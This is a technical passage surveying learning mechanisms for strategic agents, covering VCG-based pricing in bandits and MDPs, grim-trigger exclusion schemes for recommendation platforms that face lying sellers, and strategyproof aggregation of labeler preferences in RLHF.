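The proof compares two problems that a provider can hardly tell apart. In the two-customer case, sharing the cluster is worth 0.5 to each customer. The provider could instead give one customer the best possible service and serve the other so badly that it gets no value from it. The favored customer's value is still 0.5 in the first problem but slightly higher, say 0.525, in the second.

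Sharing is clearly best in both problems, since it gives a total value of 1 instead of about 0.5, but the correct prices differ. In the first problem, neither customer harms the other, so both should pay nothing. In the second, each reduces the other's value by 0.025 and should pay that amount. The provider can discover this difference only by choosing an outcome without sharing, which loses about 0.5 each time.

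After N such trials, the provider's price in each remaining round is off by about 1/√N. Bandit auctions with blind exploration have the same trade-off, so the smallest possible loss is again of order T^(2/3). A provider that tried to learn only which outcome was best would stop testing the bad one much earlier and never find the right price.

The cause is different, however. In the bandit auctions, the loss came from requiring exact truthfulness, and it would fall to order √T if advertisers were honest. Even with honest reports, the cloud provider still lacks a number it needs to compute the price. The √T result for random rebates does not contradict this, since it bounds only the welfare regret, not how far the advertisers' and seller's shares stray from their VCG levels.

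At least when values are known, truthfulness does not require knowing the best total value the others could reach without agent i, which is the part of the usual VCG payment that is hard to learn. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025), a survey of ways to charge AI agents for harm they cause one another, gives the general form of the payment. Agent i pays hᵢ minus the others' total reported value, where hᵢ can be anything that does not depend on i's own report. Honesty is optimal for every such hᵢ, including the usual choice, which is the best total the others could reach without i.

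A provider could set hᵢ to zero and avoid learning it. In the two-hour example, it would then pay 1 to A and 9 to B, giving away the entire value of the service. The cloud provider's T^(2/3) regret is therefore better understood as a result of learning how much money to collect than as a result of keeping customers honest.

### Two versions of VCG-Learn

VCG-Learn, the algorithm of Kandasamy and colleagues, alternates between free and paid phases. In each free phase, the provider gives every customer each service level once. In the paid phase that follows, it chooses the outcome with the highest estimated welfare and charges estimated VCG prices. The paid phases get longer, so the share of free rounds falls. With three service levels that the provider can combine in any way, about 21,000 of the first million rounds are free.

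One version learns only from reports in the free rounds, and the other learns from all reports. The table shows their guarantees when the provider resolves its uncertainty about prices in the customers' favor. It leaves out logarithms and factors for the number of service levels.

| | Free rounds only | All rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most a lie can gain in total | T^(2/3) | n × T^(2/3) |
| What the other customers may do | Anything | Report in a fixed pattern |
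| Most an honest customer can expect to lose | T^(2/3) | √T |
| Customers who submit their values once | Exactly truthful, never lose | Approximately truthful, never lose |

The free rounds follow a fixed schedule, so if the provider learns only from them, no customer's reports can change what the provider learns about the others, and step 1 of the VCG proof still holds. Step 2 holds only approximately, because of sampling error. The provider's estimate of an honest customer's value has an error that shrinks like t^(−1/3) in round t. A customer can gain about that much per round by lying, or about T^(2/3) over T rounds. If a customer instead submits its values once, the provider has no sampling error about that customer, who then gains nothing by lying.

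At best, a lie in this version moves the provider's estimate closer to the customer's true value. A customer may well be able to do this, because it sees how every paid round turns out while the provider ignores those results, so it soon knows the value of its usual service level better than the provider does. Such lies seem fairly harmless, since a more accurate estimate also tends to improve the allocation, but a customer who misjudges its own value could still do damage.

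If the provider learns from all rounds, a customer's reports affect which service levels everyone receives later, and therefore how much the provider learns about the other customers. The proof then requires every other customer's reports for a given service level to come from one fixed distribution. Honest reports meet this condition, as do reports that a customer always inflates by a tenth, but reports that respond to past prices or allocations may not. The proof therefore shows that honesty is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

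In exchange, honest customers are less likely to overpay. The provider may overestimate what a service level is worth to a customer, assign it at the others' expense and charge that customer for the harm. When the provider learns from all rounds, it corrects this mistake quickly because it keeps collecting results for the level it assigned.

The bounds on the gain from lying are loose for realistic run lengths. With three service levels and results between 0 and 1, the published formula for the first version limits the total gain from a lie to about 280,000 over a million rounds. That is 0.28 per round, more than a quarter of the most any service can be worth. The bound falls to 0.01 per round only after about 50 billion rounds. Actual gains may be much smaller, but Kandasamy and colleagues did not measure them. In their simulation, ten honest customers competed for one item over 3,000 rounds,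 and the version that learned from all rounds had lower regret on every measure.

The provider also has to decide who bears the uncertainty about prices. If it charges the highest price consistent with its data, the bounds on its own regret and on each customer's regret grow at most in proportion to n. If it charges the lowest, the bound on each customer's regret does not grow with n, but the bound on the provider's regret grows with n². The lowest price can be negative, in which case the provider pays a customer to use the service.

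### Exploring without rewards

In the cloud model, the provider can test a service level by assigning it. Testing is harder in an MDP because some states appear only after a particular sequence of actions. In the two-hour example, the provider must run B's jobs in both hours to learn that the second is worth 4 on a fast machine.

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms would not try this often enough. Suppose the provider knows that running A first gives 10, and its data put the value of running B twice between 7 and 9. UCB would then stop running B twice, because even 9 is less than 10. But A's price is the value of running B twice minus 1, so it could be anything from 6 to 8, and that uncertainty would remain.

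Lyu, Meng and colleagues use reward-free exploration to solve this problem. Their algorithm has three parts.

1. For the first T^(2/3) episodes, the platform ignores the reported rewards when it chooses actions. It plans as though its own uncertainty were the reward, which leads it to unfamiliar states. It charges nothing but records the reports.
2. It uses these records to estimate the best policy for everyone together and, for each agent, the best total the others could reach alone. With n agents, this means solving n + 1 planning problems.
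3. It follows the first policy in the remaining episodes and charges each agent the estimated VCG price.

In a million episodes, the platform explores for about 10,000. The method also works with very many states if the MDP is linear. In a linear MDP, the platform can describe each state and action by a short list of known features, and expected rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state are weighted sums of those features. This lets the platform generalize to states it has never visited.

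Lyu, Meng and colleagues prove that the regrets for welfare, agents and seller are all of order T^(2/3), and so is the most an agent can gain by lying. They extend the two-problem argument to show that no algorithm can improve on this exponent for the largest of the three regrets, even when agents are honest. If the platform also learns from the paid episodes, the part of its welfare regret that comes from estimation errors falls to order √T, but the exploration phase still adds regret of order T^(2/3).

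The bound also grows with the cube of the number of steps per episode, so the result is weaker for long episodes than it looks from the exponent. With ten steps per episode and a million episodes, ten cubed times T^(2/3) is 10 million, which is as much as one agent could collect in total.

### Learning prices from records

A platform that cannot experiment might try to learn prices from past data. *Pessimism meets VCG* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from K recorded episodes of states, actions and the rewards agents reported. The platform has no further contact with the agents while it learns. Like PLAN, the algorithm for strategic MDPs, the paper's algorithm chooses a policy pessimistically, judging each candidate by a low estimate of its value.

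Agent i's VCG price is the value the others could have had without i minus the value they get now. Underestimating the first value lowers the price and underestimating the second raises it, so pessimism alone is not suitable for prices. Lyu, Wang and colleagues therefore combine high and low estimates.

If the records cover the relevant policies well enough, the loss compared with exact VCG and the departures from truthfulness and individual rationality all shrink in proportion to K^(−1/3), where K is the number of records. Halving these errors takes eight times as many records. The method also needs a family of functions that can approximate the long-run value of any policy under any reward function the agents report.

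The main practical difficulty is likely to be gaps in the records. Lyu, Wang and colleagues do not require the records to cover every state and action, which is an advance on methods that do. But prices depend on what the platform would have done without each agent, and a well-run market may have few records of that. If the cloud provider has always run A's job first, it cannot learn from its records what B's second job would be worth on a fast machine, unless it can infer this from similar situations.

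### Markets that do not restart

Many markets never return to a fixed starting point. Leon and Etesami give the examples of emission licences and radio spectrum, which sellers auction repeatedly as the market changes. In their model, the seller tries to maximise average welfare over an unlimited number of rounds, and bidders report their results after each one.

Continuous operation causes two new problems. When the seller changes its allocation policy, the market takes time to settle, and results from the transition are misleading. A dishonest bidder could also steer the market into a bad state, with no restart to undo the damage. The algorithm therefore keeps each policy for an extended period and charges nothing while the market adjusts at the start. It also tries every action in every state with a minimum frequency δ, which gives it data on policies that it never follows but needs in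 order to compute prices.

The proofs assume that, whatever the seller does, the market can move from any state to any other in a single round with at least a fixed probability. This is demanding because, if the state were a price level, the market would need to be able to jump from the lowest price to the highest in one round.

The forced trials also cost welfare. Let ε be the loss per round that the seller accepts for them. Leaving out the number of bidders and other constants, regret is then at most

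εT + δ^(−1/3) × T^(2/3).

Leon and Etesami write that a seller who knows T can set ε to about T^(−1/3) and get regret of order T^(2/3). This does not seem to follow from their bound, because δ has to shrink along with ε, and trying an inferior action with frequency δ normally adds regret proportional to δ. If δ is proportional to ε, their choice of ε gives a bound of order T^(7/9), and the best choice, about T^(−1/4), gives T^(3/4). For a million rounds, T^(7/9) is about 46,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3). A sharper proof might recover the T^(2/3) bound.

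### What agents can lie about

The guarantees also differ in the lies they cover. In the table, "IR" stands for individual rationality.

| Mechanism | What is exact | What is approximate | What an agent may misreport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markov VCG, known environment | Truthfulness, IR, efficiency | Nothing | Its reward function, once |
| VCG-Learn, free rounds only | Truthfulness and, with customer-friendly prices, IR for customers who submit values once | Both properties for the rest; efficiency | Any result, in any way that depends on the past |
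| VCG-Learn, all rounds | IR for customers who submit values once, with customer-friendly prices | Everything else | The same, if the others report in a fixed pattern |
| Lyu, Meng and colleagues | Nothing | Truthfulness, IR, efficiency | Its rewards, according to one fixed false function |
| Lyu, Wang and colleagues | Nothing | Truthfulness, IR, efficiency | The recorded rewards, according to one fixed false function |
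| Leon and Etesami, unknown market | Nothing | Truthfulness, IR, efficiency | Any result, if the others report in a fixed pattern |

An agent with one fixed false reward function tells the same lie whenever the same situation arises. It can always halve its reported reward, for example, but it cannot report honestly for a thousand episodes and then start exaggerating. This restriction probably matters little when the platform of Lyu, Meng and colleagues learns only during the exploration phase. Reports do not influence which actions the platform tries in that phase, so an agent that varies its lies changes only the averages the platform computes. The restriction matters more if the platform keeps learning from paid episodes. An agent's reports then affect later policies, which in turn affect the data the platform collects about everyone else, so the agent might do better by adapting its lies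 to what the platform has learned.

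## Threats of exclusion where no money changes hands

Auctions and VCG prices influence agents through money. A platform that neither charges nor pays its sellers has to influence them by threatening to stop recommending them. Kleine Buening and colleagues model this threat on the grim trigger strategy from the theory of repeated games. Suppose two fishing crews share a lake and agree to limit their catches. A crew that follows grim trigger keeps to its limit until the other crew breaks the agreement, then overfishes forever. The prospect of losing all future cooperation can keep both crews within their limits.

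Noise can hide a single false description, so a platform permanently expels a seller only once the evidence of lying is strong enough. Whether this deters the seller depends on how much it can gain by lying before it is expelled and how many recommendations it could have earned honestly afterwards.

### Screening out clickbait

In the clickbait model, a platform that always recommended the most valuable item gave that item's seller a reason to raise its click-rate to 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues address this with UCB-S (UCB with screening).

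1. For each seller, the platform tracks the average click-rate and the average value of a click. Their margins of error are √(2 ln T / n) after n recommendations and √(2 ln T / m) after m clicks.
2. It recommends the remaining seller with the highest estimated value plus margin.
3. It works out the click-rate it would prefer for every value within the seller's margin. If the seller's plausible click-rates all lie above these preferred rates, or all lie below them, it expels the seller for good.
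4. If no sellers remain, it recommends all of them at random until the run ends.

The earlier item has a true value of 0.8 and a preferred click-rate of 0.88. If its seller sets the click-rate to 1 and the observed averages match their expected values, the platform has enough evidence to expel the seller after about 6,600 recommendations. At a click-rate of 0.94, it needs about 27,000. At 0.92, it needs more than 50,000, the length of the run, so a seller that the platform recommends every round can collect about 46,000 clicks without being expelled. The platform then loses about 0.008 per round, compared with 0.072 when the click-rate is 1.

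In every equilibrium, the best seller's click-rate is within about √(K ln T / T) of the preferred one. Sellers of less valuable items deviate further from it because they have less to lose. If an item's value is Δ below the best, UCB tries it only about ln T / Δ² times, enough to measure its click-rate to within about Δ. These sellers can therefore exaggerate more, but the platform rarely recommends them.

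Regret is at most of order √(KT) in every equilibrium, ignoring logarithms. No mechanism can guarantee a lower order, even in its best equilibrium. If the platform wants as many clicks on valuable items as possible, the sellers' desire for clicks doesn't harm the platform, but the platform still has to find the best item, as in an ordinary bandit.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also simulated four sellers with values between 0.675 and 0.75 over 20 epochs of 50,000 rounds. Each seller started with a click-rate of 1 and adjusted it after each epoch in whichever direction seemed to bring more clicks. Under UCB-S, the best seller ended close to its preferred rate of 0.825, while the others stayed further above their own preferred rates. Under ordinary UCB, all four stayed near 1. UCB-S did worse than UCB at first, because it expelled the sellers and then had to choose at random, and the threat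 of expulsion helped the platform only after the sellers had adapted to it.

### Comparing claims with results

A clickbait seller chooses one click rate for the whole run, whereas a seller in the model with false descriptions can lie to some users but not others. If the platform knows the true weights θ*, it can use the Greedy Grim Trigger Mechanism.

1. The platform uses θ* to convert each remaining seller's description into a claimed value.
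2. It recommends the item with the highest claimed value.
3. It compares the chosen seller's total claims with the total reward from its items. If the claims are higher by more than 2√(n ln T) after n selections, it expels the seller for good.
4. If no sellers remain, it stops making recommendations and earns nothing more.

In a run of 10,000 rounds, a seller who claims 0.9 for items worth 0.4 can expect to be selected about 150 times before being excluded. Lying is therefore a bad choice for a seller who could win 2,000 more rounds honestly. But a seller whose item is never the best would win no rounds honestly, and near the end of the run no seller has many rounds left to win. The threat of exclusion cannot deter sellers in either position, so protection against them depends on how quickly the platform detects their lies.

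A careful seller can hide more exaggeration than the 2√(n ln T) in step 3 suggests. Its items may do better than expected by luck, and the analysis allows for luck of up to another 2√(n ln T). Except in very unlikely cases, a seller's total exaggeration before expulsion is therefore at most about

4√(n ln T).

For a seller that the platform chooses in every round, this is about 1,200 units over 10,000 rounds, or 12 percent of the largest possible reward. Over a million rounds, it is about 15,000 units, or 1.5 percent.

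This limit is the basis of the proof that honesty is an approximate Nash equilibrium. To take a round from an honest rival, a seller has to exaggerate by at least the rival's lead. If every lead is at least Δ, a seller can steal at most 4√(n ln T)/Δ rounds. In a run of a million rounds, that is about 30,000 when Δ is 0.5 and about 150,000, or 15 percent, when Δ is 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat Δ as a constant, so they leave it out when they state that the gain from lying is of order √T. The guarantee is much weaker than this suggests in a market with many close competitors.

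### What the threat costs the platform

The regret bound for every equilibrium has two parts. The first is the platform's loss from choosing a worse item because of exaggeration while the seller with the best item is still available. This loss is at most 4√(KT ln T), or about 33,000 for five sellers (K) and a million rounds (T). The second is the platform's loss in rounds after it has expelled the seller with the best item. The factor K² in the bound comes from this second part.

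1. If a seller is always honest, its rivals can take only about √(KT) of the rounds in which it has the best item. In equilibrium, every seller gets at least as many selections as honesty would bring, because otherwise it would switch to honesty.
2. The platform makes one recommendation per round. If each of the other K − 1 sellers gets all but about √(KT) of the rounds in which it has the best item, the remaining seller can win at most about K√(KT) rounds beyond its own.
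3. If the platform expelled a seller who would have had the best item in many more rounds than this, the seller would end up with less than honesty guarantees. Expulsion therefore costs each seller at most about K√(KT) such rounds on average, and all K sellers together at most K²√(KT).

Tracking the constants in the proof gives a bound of 4K²√(KT ln T)/Δ on the second part. With five sellers and a Δ of 0.5, the bound drops below T, the largest possible loss, only after about three million rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect the K² is a weakness of their proof and conjecture that the best possible regret grows with √K. UCB-S already achieves this for clickbait, where each seller makes only one choice.

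Only the second part relies on equilibrium play. The limit on the loss from manipulation holds however the sellers behave, as long as they never understate their value. But sellers who misjudge the threat can seriously harm the platform. Suppose one seller has the best item for half of users, by a margin of 0.5, and its marketing agency manipulates so aggressively that the seller is expelled after 1,000 of 10,000 rounds. The platform then loses about 2,250 over the remaining rounds, and only the seller's rivals benefit.

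At that point the platform would do better to take the seller back. But if sellers expect this, they have less reason to be honest. The theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the platform commits to its algorithm in advance. A real platform might prefer a suspension of a few months, which *COBRA* also suggests, but nobody has yet proved comparable guarantees for temporary exclusion in this model.

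### Predicting rewards without learning the true weights

A platform that does not know θ* cannot check claims this way, but the Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism doesn't need to learn θ*. To choose well, the platform only has to predict the reward from each seller's next item, given what that seller says about it.

Suppose items have a single feature, the true weight is 1, and one seller doubles every number it reports, so it describes an item worth 0.4 as 0.8. The platform will estimate a weight of 0.5 from this seller's results. That weight is wrong for describing what users like, but it converts the seller's reports into correct predictions, so the lie no longer affects any decision.

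The mechanism works as follows.

1. For each seller, the platform fits a separate set of weights to that seller's own past descriptions and rewards. It also calculates a margin of error for each new prediction.
2. It recommends the remaining seller with the highest prediction plus margin.
3. It records the chosen seller's prediction minus its margin, as a cautious estimate of the reward. If the total of these estimates exceeds the seller's total reward by more than 2√(n ln T), it expels the seller for good.

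Fitting a separate weight for each seller prevents other sellers, even colluding ones, from distorting that seller's prediction. Suppose an honest seller reports 0.8 and delivers 0.8, a rival reports 1 and delivers 0.4, and the platform has chosen each equally often. One weight fitted to both records would be about 0.63. The platform would then predict 0.51 for the honest seller and 0.63 for the rival, and choose the rival even though it delivers less. If the rival instead reported 0.4 and delivered 0.8, the shared weight would rise to 1.2, and the honest seller would seem to have promised 0.96 and fallen short.

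The platform must also keep its old predictions rather than recalculate them with the latest weights, even though those weights use the most data. The platform chose the latest weights to fit the same rewards it uses as a check, so the recalculated predictions can hide a lie.

For example, suppose a seller honestly reports 0.5 for its first 50,000 selections, and the platform learns a weight of 1. The seller then reports 1 for items worth 0.4. After another 20,000 selections, it has delivered a total reward of 33,000, and the fitted weight has fallen to 0.63. With this weight, the predictions for the whole record add up to only 28,400, so the seller appears to have delivered more than it promised. But the predictions the platform made at the time add up to about 40,200, which is 7,200 more than the seller delivered. This shortfall is larger than the combined margins of about 6,100 in a million-round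 run, so the platform expels the seller.

If descriptions have d features, honesty is an approximate Nash equilibrium under this mechanism, and a seller can gain at most order d√(KT) in total by lying. Regret under honest reporting is of the same order. In every equilibrium, regret is at most of order dK²√(KT), which again combines a term of order d√(KT) from manipulation with a larger term from the threat. LinUCB has regret of order d√T when sellers are honest, so keeping separate weights increases regret by a factor of √K. If every seller's false reports follow a fixed linear pattern, as in the doubling example, regret is of order d√(KT) in every equilibrium.

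Both grim trigger mechanisms assume that sellers do not understate their value. An earlier example showed that this assumption is necessary for any low-regret algorithm. When θ* is unknown, the assumption is harder to interpret, since it means that the platform's optimistic estimate for a seller's report is never below the item's true value. That estimate depends on the seller's whole record, so a seller that does not track the platform's calculations could violate the assumption without meaning to.

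### How simulated sellers respond

Kleine Buening and colleagues compared the Optimistic Grim Trigger with LinUCB using five sellers over 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds, and averaged the results over ten runs. Each seller started with an honest list of five product features. After each epoch, each seller changed its list slightly in the direction that seemed likely to win more recommendations.

In the first epoch, when all the sellers were honest, LinUCB had lower regret than the Optimistic Grim Trigger because it could pool the sellers' data. As the sellers adapted, LinUCB got steadily worse, and by the last epoch it was almost as bad as choosing at random. The Optimistic Grim Trigger's regret stayed about the same throughout. Sellers kept falsifying their features, but this had little effect on how often it selected each of them.

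The theory predicts this, because the mechanism limits the effect of lies without requiring accurate descriptions. A platform that also shows the descriptions to its users would need more than this mechanism, because those users would still read false claims.

The experiment is a fairly weak test of the mechanism. Each seller used one false list for a whole epoch, so it could not build up a good record and then change its lie, as in the example above. Sellers taking small steps over 20 epochs may also miss a complicated but profitable strategy. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the mechanism works against sellers who experiment with their listings than against sellers who study the algorithm.

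### Checking sellers against one another

To test a seller, *COBRA* fits weights to everyone else's descriptions and rewards, then uses those weights to make a cautious estimate of what the seller's items should have delivered. It expels the seller if this estimate is too far above the actual rewards. Like a VCG payment, the benchmark leaves out the seller's own reports.

To choose an item, the algorithm pools all the data, as LinUCB does. It skips a seller if the pooled optimistic estimate for the seller's item is higher than the estimate made without that seller's data, unless every seller fails this check. The table compares the algorithm's guarantees with those of the Optimistic Grim Trigger, leaving out logarithms and treating the smallest lead Δ as a constant.

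| | Optimistic Grim Trigger | *COBRA* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data used to test a seller | Its own | Other sellers' |
| Regret if everyone is honest | d√(KT) | d√T |
| Regret if sellers exaggerate | dK²√(KT), in equilibrium | Cd√T + √(KT), in or out of equilibrium |
| Most a lone liar can gain in total | d√(KT) | Cd√T + √(KT) |
| How rewards depend on features | Weighted sum | Weighted sum or more complex functions |

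The constant C measures how much less certain the platform's predictions become when it leaves out one seller's data. C is close to 1 when many sellers offer similar goods, but can grow to order √T for a seller with unique goods, which makes the bounds useless.

The results in the last column for dishonest sellers also need the strong assumption that the platform's pooled optimistic estimate never falls below what an item would be worth if its description were true. But persistent lying pulls this estimate down. If a seller keeps claiming 1 and delivering 0.25, the platform learns to expect about 0.25 from such a description, and the assumption fails. *COBRA* proves that a modified version of the algorithm satisfies the assumption if total exaggeration stays below a known limit, but the strategic model was meant to avoid relying on such a manipulation budget.

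In one of the paper's examples, an honest seller offers an item worth 0.5, and a rival claims that an item worth 0.25 is worth 1. The pooled weight falls to 0.25, so the platform expects 0.25 from the rival and only 0.125 from the honest seller. It recommends the rival in every round and never collects data on the honest seller, so it has nothing to compare the rival with. The platform's regret is 0.25 per round.

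The Optimistic Grim Trigger would learn a weight of 0.25 for the rival but remain uncertain about the honest seller, so it would soon try the honest seller's item and find that it is better. Separate records therefore work in this example where pooled ones fail, although *COBRA* argues that testing a seller only against its own record may be ineffective because the platform has no outside standard.

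Testing each seller against the others' data also lets a liar interfere with competitors' tests. A false report could make an honest competitor's results look too low and get it expelled, so the guarantee limiting a lone liar's gain explicitly excludes such cases. If several sellers lie, even independently, each one's benchmark includes the others' false data.

*COBRA* had lower regret than the Optimistic Grim Trigger in its experiments with five sellers, ten features and 1,000 users, both when all sellers were honest and when one exaggerated. Pooling data across sellers probably explains much of this, since a pooled method estimates ten weights and the Optimistic Grim Trigger estimates 50. *COBRA* seems the better choice for a short run in a market with many similar, mostly honest sellers. If sellers are few or their goods are distinctive, it is safer to estimate each seller separately,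 as the Optimistic Grim Trigger does.

### Choosing one candidate at the end

Li and Zhong designed MESHA, short for Mechanism-Enforced Sequential Halving, for a hiring platform that only needs to make one good choice at the end, so poor interviews along the way do not count against it. The platform divides its interviews equally among several stages and, within each stage, among the remaining candidates. At the end of a stage, it expels candidates who did much worse than their profiles predicted, then keeps the better half of the field. With eight candidates and 800 interviews, it gives each candidate 33 interviews in the first stage, each of the remaining four 66 in the second, and each of the last two 133 in the third.

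The threat of exclusion seems to have little effect here. At the end of a stage, MESHA fits each candidate's weights to that stage's interviews, then uses those weights to check the same interviews. Kleine Buening and colleagues warned against this kind of check. A candidate's true score is the same in every interview. If that score is not negative, the fitted predictions will exceed the actual results by more than the margins of error only through very unusual luck, so the candidate will almost always pass, whatever profile it submits.

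The same property keeps false profiles from doing much harm. A candidate's fitted score cannot rise far above its average interview result, so the candidate gains little by inventing qualifications. MESHA's robustness appears to come both from scoring each candidate on its own results and from the equal interviews that stop weaker candidates from keeping the best one out.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' main theorem about the Optimistic Grim Trigger allows sellers' reports to mispredict their rewards and relies on equilibrium play to limit such lies. They require exact prediction only for the better bound without K². Li and Zhong describe exact prediction as a requirement of the mechanism when they say that their own assumptions are weaker.

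MESHA's guarantee also requires about 1.4 billion interviews to cover a target accuracy of 0.1 with eight candidates and three features each. In simulations with the same numbers of candidates and features, the algorithm failed to find the best candidate 18.8 percent of the time with 60 interviews and 5.6 percent with 800. A leading method that used the reported profiles to allocate interviews failed almost every time as the number of interviews grew, even after Li and Zhong added the exclusion test to it. With 64 candidates and 1,500 interviews, MESHA's failure rate was about 11 percentage points lower than that of the Optimistic Grim Trigger, which Kleine Buening and colleagues did not design for choosing a single winner.

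MESHA also did better than methods that ignore profiles, which is harder to explain. If a candidate submits the same profile every time, its fitted score is just its average interview result, moved slightly toward zero. The profile then adds no information about the candidate's ability, so an employer could probably do about as well by comparing average interview results.

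## Strategic feedback in training from human preferences

Sellers and job candidates lie to be chosen, but people who compare a chatbot's answers may lie because they care how the finished chatbot behaves. Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which labelers see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these labels to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

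The reward model is usually based on the Bradley–Terry formula. If response A is worth x more than response B to a labeler, the labeler picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This probability is 50 percent when x is 0, 73 percent when x is 1 and 95 percent when x is 3. The developer can therefore estimate how strong a preference is from how consistently the labeler chooses.

Pooling labels from people who disagree is in effect a vote. According to An and Du, common training objectives implicitly use the Borda count, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. Voters can manipulate a Borda count by ranking their favorite's strongest rival last, and labelers can misreport their preferences in a similar way.

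### Exaggerating a preference

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model k labelers who each judge n pairs of responses that the developer picks. A labeler's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its d known features, with private weights that differ between labelers. Each labeler wants the finished model to do well according to their own weights, and may label as if those weights were different. The developer wants to maximize welfare, the average reward across labelers, and makes no payments to them.

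Suppose two labelers have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model can give response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or response b, with features (3/4, 0).

| | Response a | Response b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeler 1's true reward, weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2's true reward, weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| True average | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Labeler 1's reported reward, weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
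| Average the developer sees after the lie | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If both labelers are honest, the developer trains the model to give response a. If labeler 1 labels as if it disliked the second feature, the developer chooses b instead. Labeler 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and average welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

This lie would be hard to spot. Labeler 1 really does prefer b, and under the Bradley–Terry formula it would honestly choose b over a 56 percent of the time. It only has to raise that to 68 percent to imitate the false weights.

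A developer who maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler has the same problem. If labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), honest labels lead to response a, which gives both labelers 0.5. Labeler 1 can again report (1, −1) and get b, which leaves labeler 2 with 0.375. The lie raises average welfare to about 0.56 but defeats the developer's aim of protecting the worst-off.

The damage can be much larger. Suppose ten labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about a feature that hardly varies. Response a is worth 0.1 to each of the ten, and response b is worth 0.01 to the eleventh. Neither is worth anything to anyone else. Response b also scores very high on a third feature that nobody cares about. By pretending to care about that feature with a weight of 1, the eleventh labeler can get b chosen. It gains 0.01, and the others lose about 1 in total.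 Kleine Buening and colleagues use a case like this to show that one strategic labeler can destroy nearly all the welfare. The example requires the other ten to have weak preferences, because the model caps the total strength a labeler can report. If each of the ten had a weight of 1 on accuracy, the eleventh could not outweigh them.

### A limit that more data cannot remove

An exactly truthful method would prevent these lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best model's welfare. They do this by turning any truthful RLHF method into a voting rule.

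1. Take an election with k voters, and represent each candidate as a response with a feature of its own.
2. Represent each voter as a labeler with a weight of 1 on its first choice, slightly less than 1 on its second choice and almost 0 on the rest.
3. Run the RLHF method and elect the response it selects. If labelers cannot gain by lying, neither can voters.
4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic rule of this kind either always follows the same voter or never elects more than two of the candidates.

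Both kinds of rule can choose a response with a very low average reward. Suppose the method always follows labeler 1, whose reward is 1 for response a and 0.99 for b, while the other nine labelers get 1 from b and almost nothing from a. The method picks a, for an average of about 0.1, when b would give nearly 1. A rule that can only choose between two responses does badly if every labeler gets almost nothing from either.

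The limit holds even without noise, when the developer has unlimited data and knows exactly what weights each labeler is reporting. Sellers who exaggerate can go undetected because customer satisfaction varies randomly, but labelers can gain from lying simply because they want different things from a single model.

The published proof has a gap for methods that choose at random, where it relies on a different theorem, Gibbard's later result about lotteries. Kleine Buening and colleagues take this theorem to allow only mixtures of dictatorships and two-candidate rules, but it also allows other rules that depend on a single voter. For example, a rule could draw a voter at random and toss a coin between that voter's two favorites, and nobody would gain by lying. In the proof's hard case, all voters have different first choices but share a second choice, so this rule elects the shared choice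 half the time. That gives slightly more than half the best welfare instead of 1/k. If every voter ranked two favorites of their own ahead of the shared choice, the rule would fall back to about 1/k, so the limit probably holds, but the proof needs repair.

If no reward is negative, a lottery reaches 1/k. The developer draws one labeler at random and trains the model to suit that labeler, who then gets at least as much as under the best compromise.

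### Deciding each feature separately

To avoid the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem to cases where the average feature values the model can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a rectangle in any number of dimensions. The developer can then set each feature anywhere within its range without affecting the others.

Suppose each feature ranges from −1 to 1. The best model for a given set of weights then has a value of 1 for every feature with a positive weight and −1 for every feature with a negative one. Only the signs of the weights matter, so choosing a model means making d separate choices between two directions, one for each feature. A majority vote between two options is truthful because a voter can't gain by voting against its preference. The median of the labelers' weights for a feature is positive when most of the weights are, so taking the median gives the same result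 as a majority vote, and a labeler with a weight of 0.3 gains nothing by reporting 30.

The earlier example breaks this assumption, because the model could have more of the first feature only by giving up the second. If it could set them separately, it could offer (3/4, 1/2), which both labelers like best, and neither would have a reason to lie. Real responses have many such trade-offs. For example, a response cannot be both very short and very thorough, and the features a neural network learns are usually correlated. The assumption therefore removes much of the conflict that makes the general problem hard.

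### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

A developer does not see the weights directly and has to estimate them from labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's actual choices most probable.

1. For each labeler separately, compute the maximum likelihood estimate from that labeler's n labels.
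2. Around each estimate, mark out all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the labels. The margin shrinks like √(d/n) and is wider for features that the comparisons rarely tested.
3. Pick one set of weights from within each labeler's margin and take the median for each feature. Collect the medians from every possible pick.
4. Score each policy, meaning each way the finished model could respond, by its lowest reward under any of the collected medians.
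5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in step 4 stops the algorithm from relying on preferences that the data barely support, but it also gives some labelers a reason to lie. Suppose three labelers have weights of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 for brevity, and the estimates are correct, with a margin of 0.4 either way. The median could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7. Because it could be negative, the algorithm sets brevity to 0. The labeler with a weight of 0.3 would prefer 1. If it labels as if its weight were 0.6, the lowest possible median rises to 0.2, the algorithm sets brevity to 1, and the labeler gains 0.3.

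With unlimited data, the algorithm would have set brevity to 1 anyway, so this lie corrects an error. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a similar result in general. They show that a labeler never benefits from reversing the sign of a weight, and that their bound on welfare does not get worse when a labeler exaggerates a weight without changing its sign.

The most a labeler can gain by lying, whatever the others do, is of order

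κ√(d/n)

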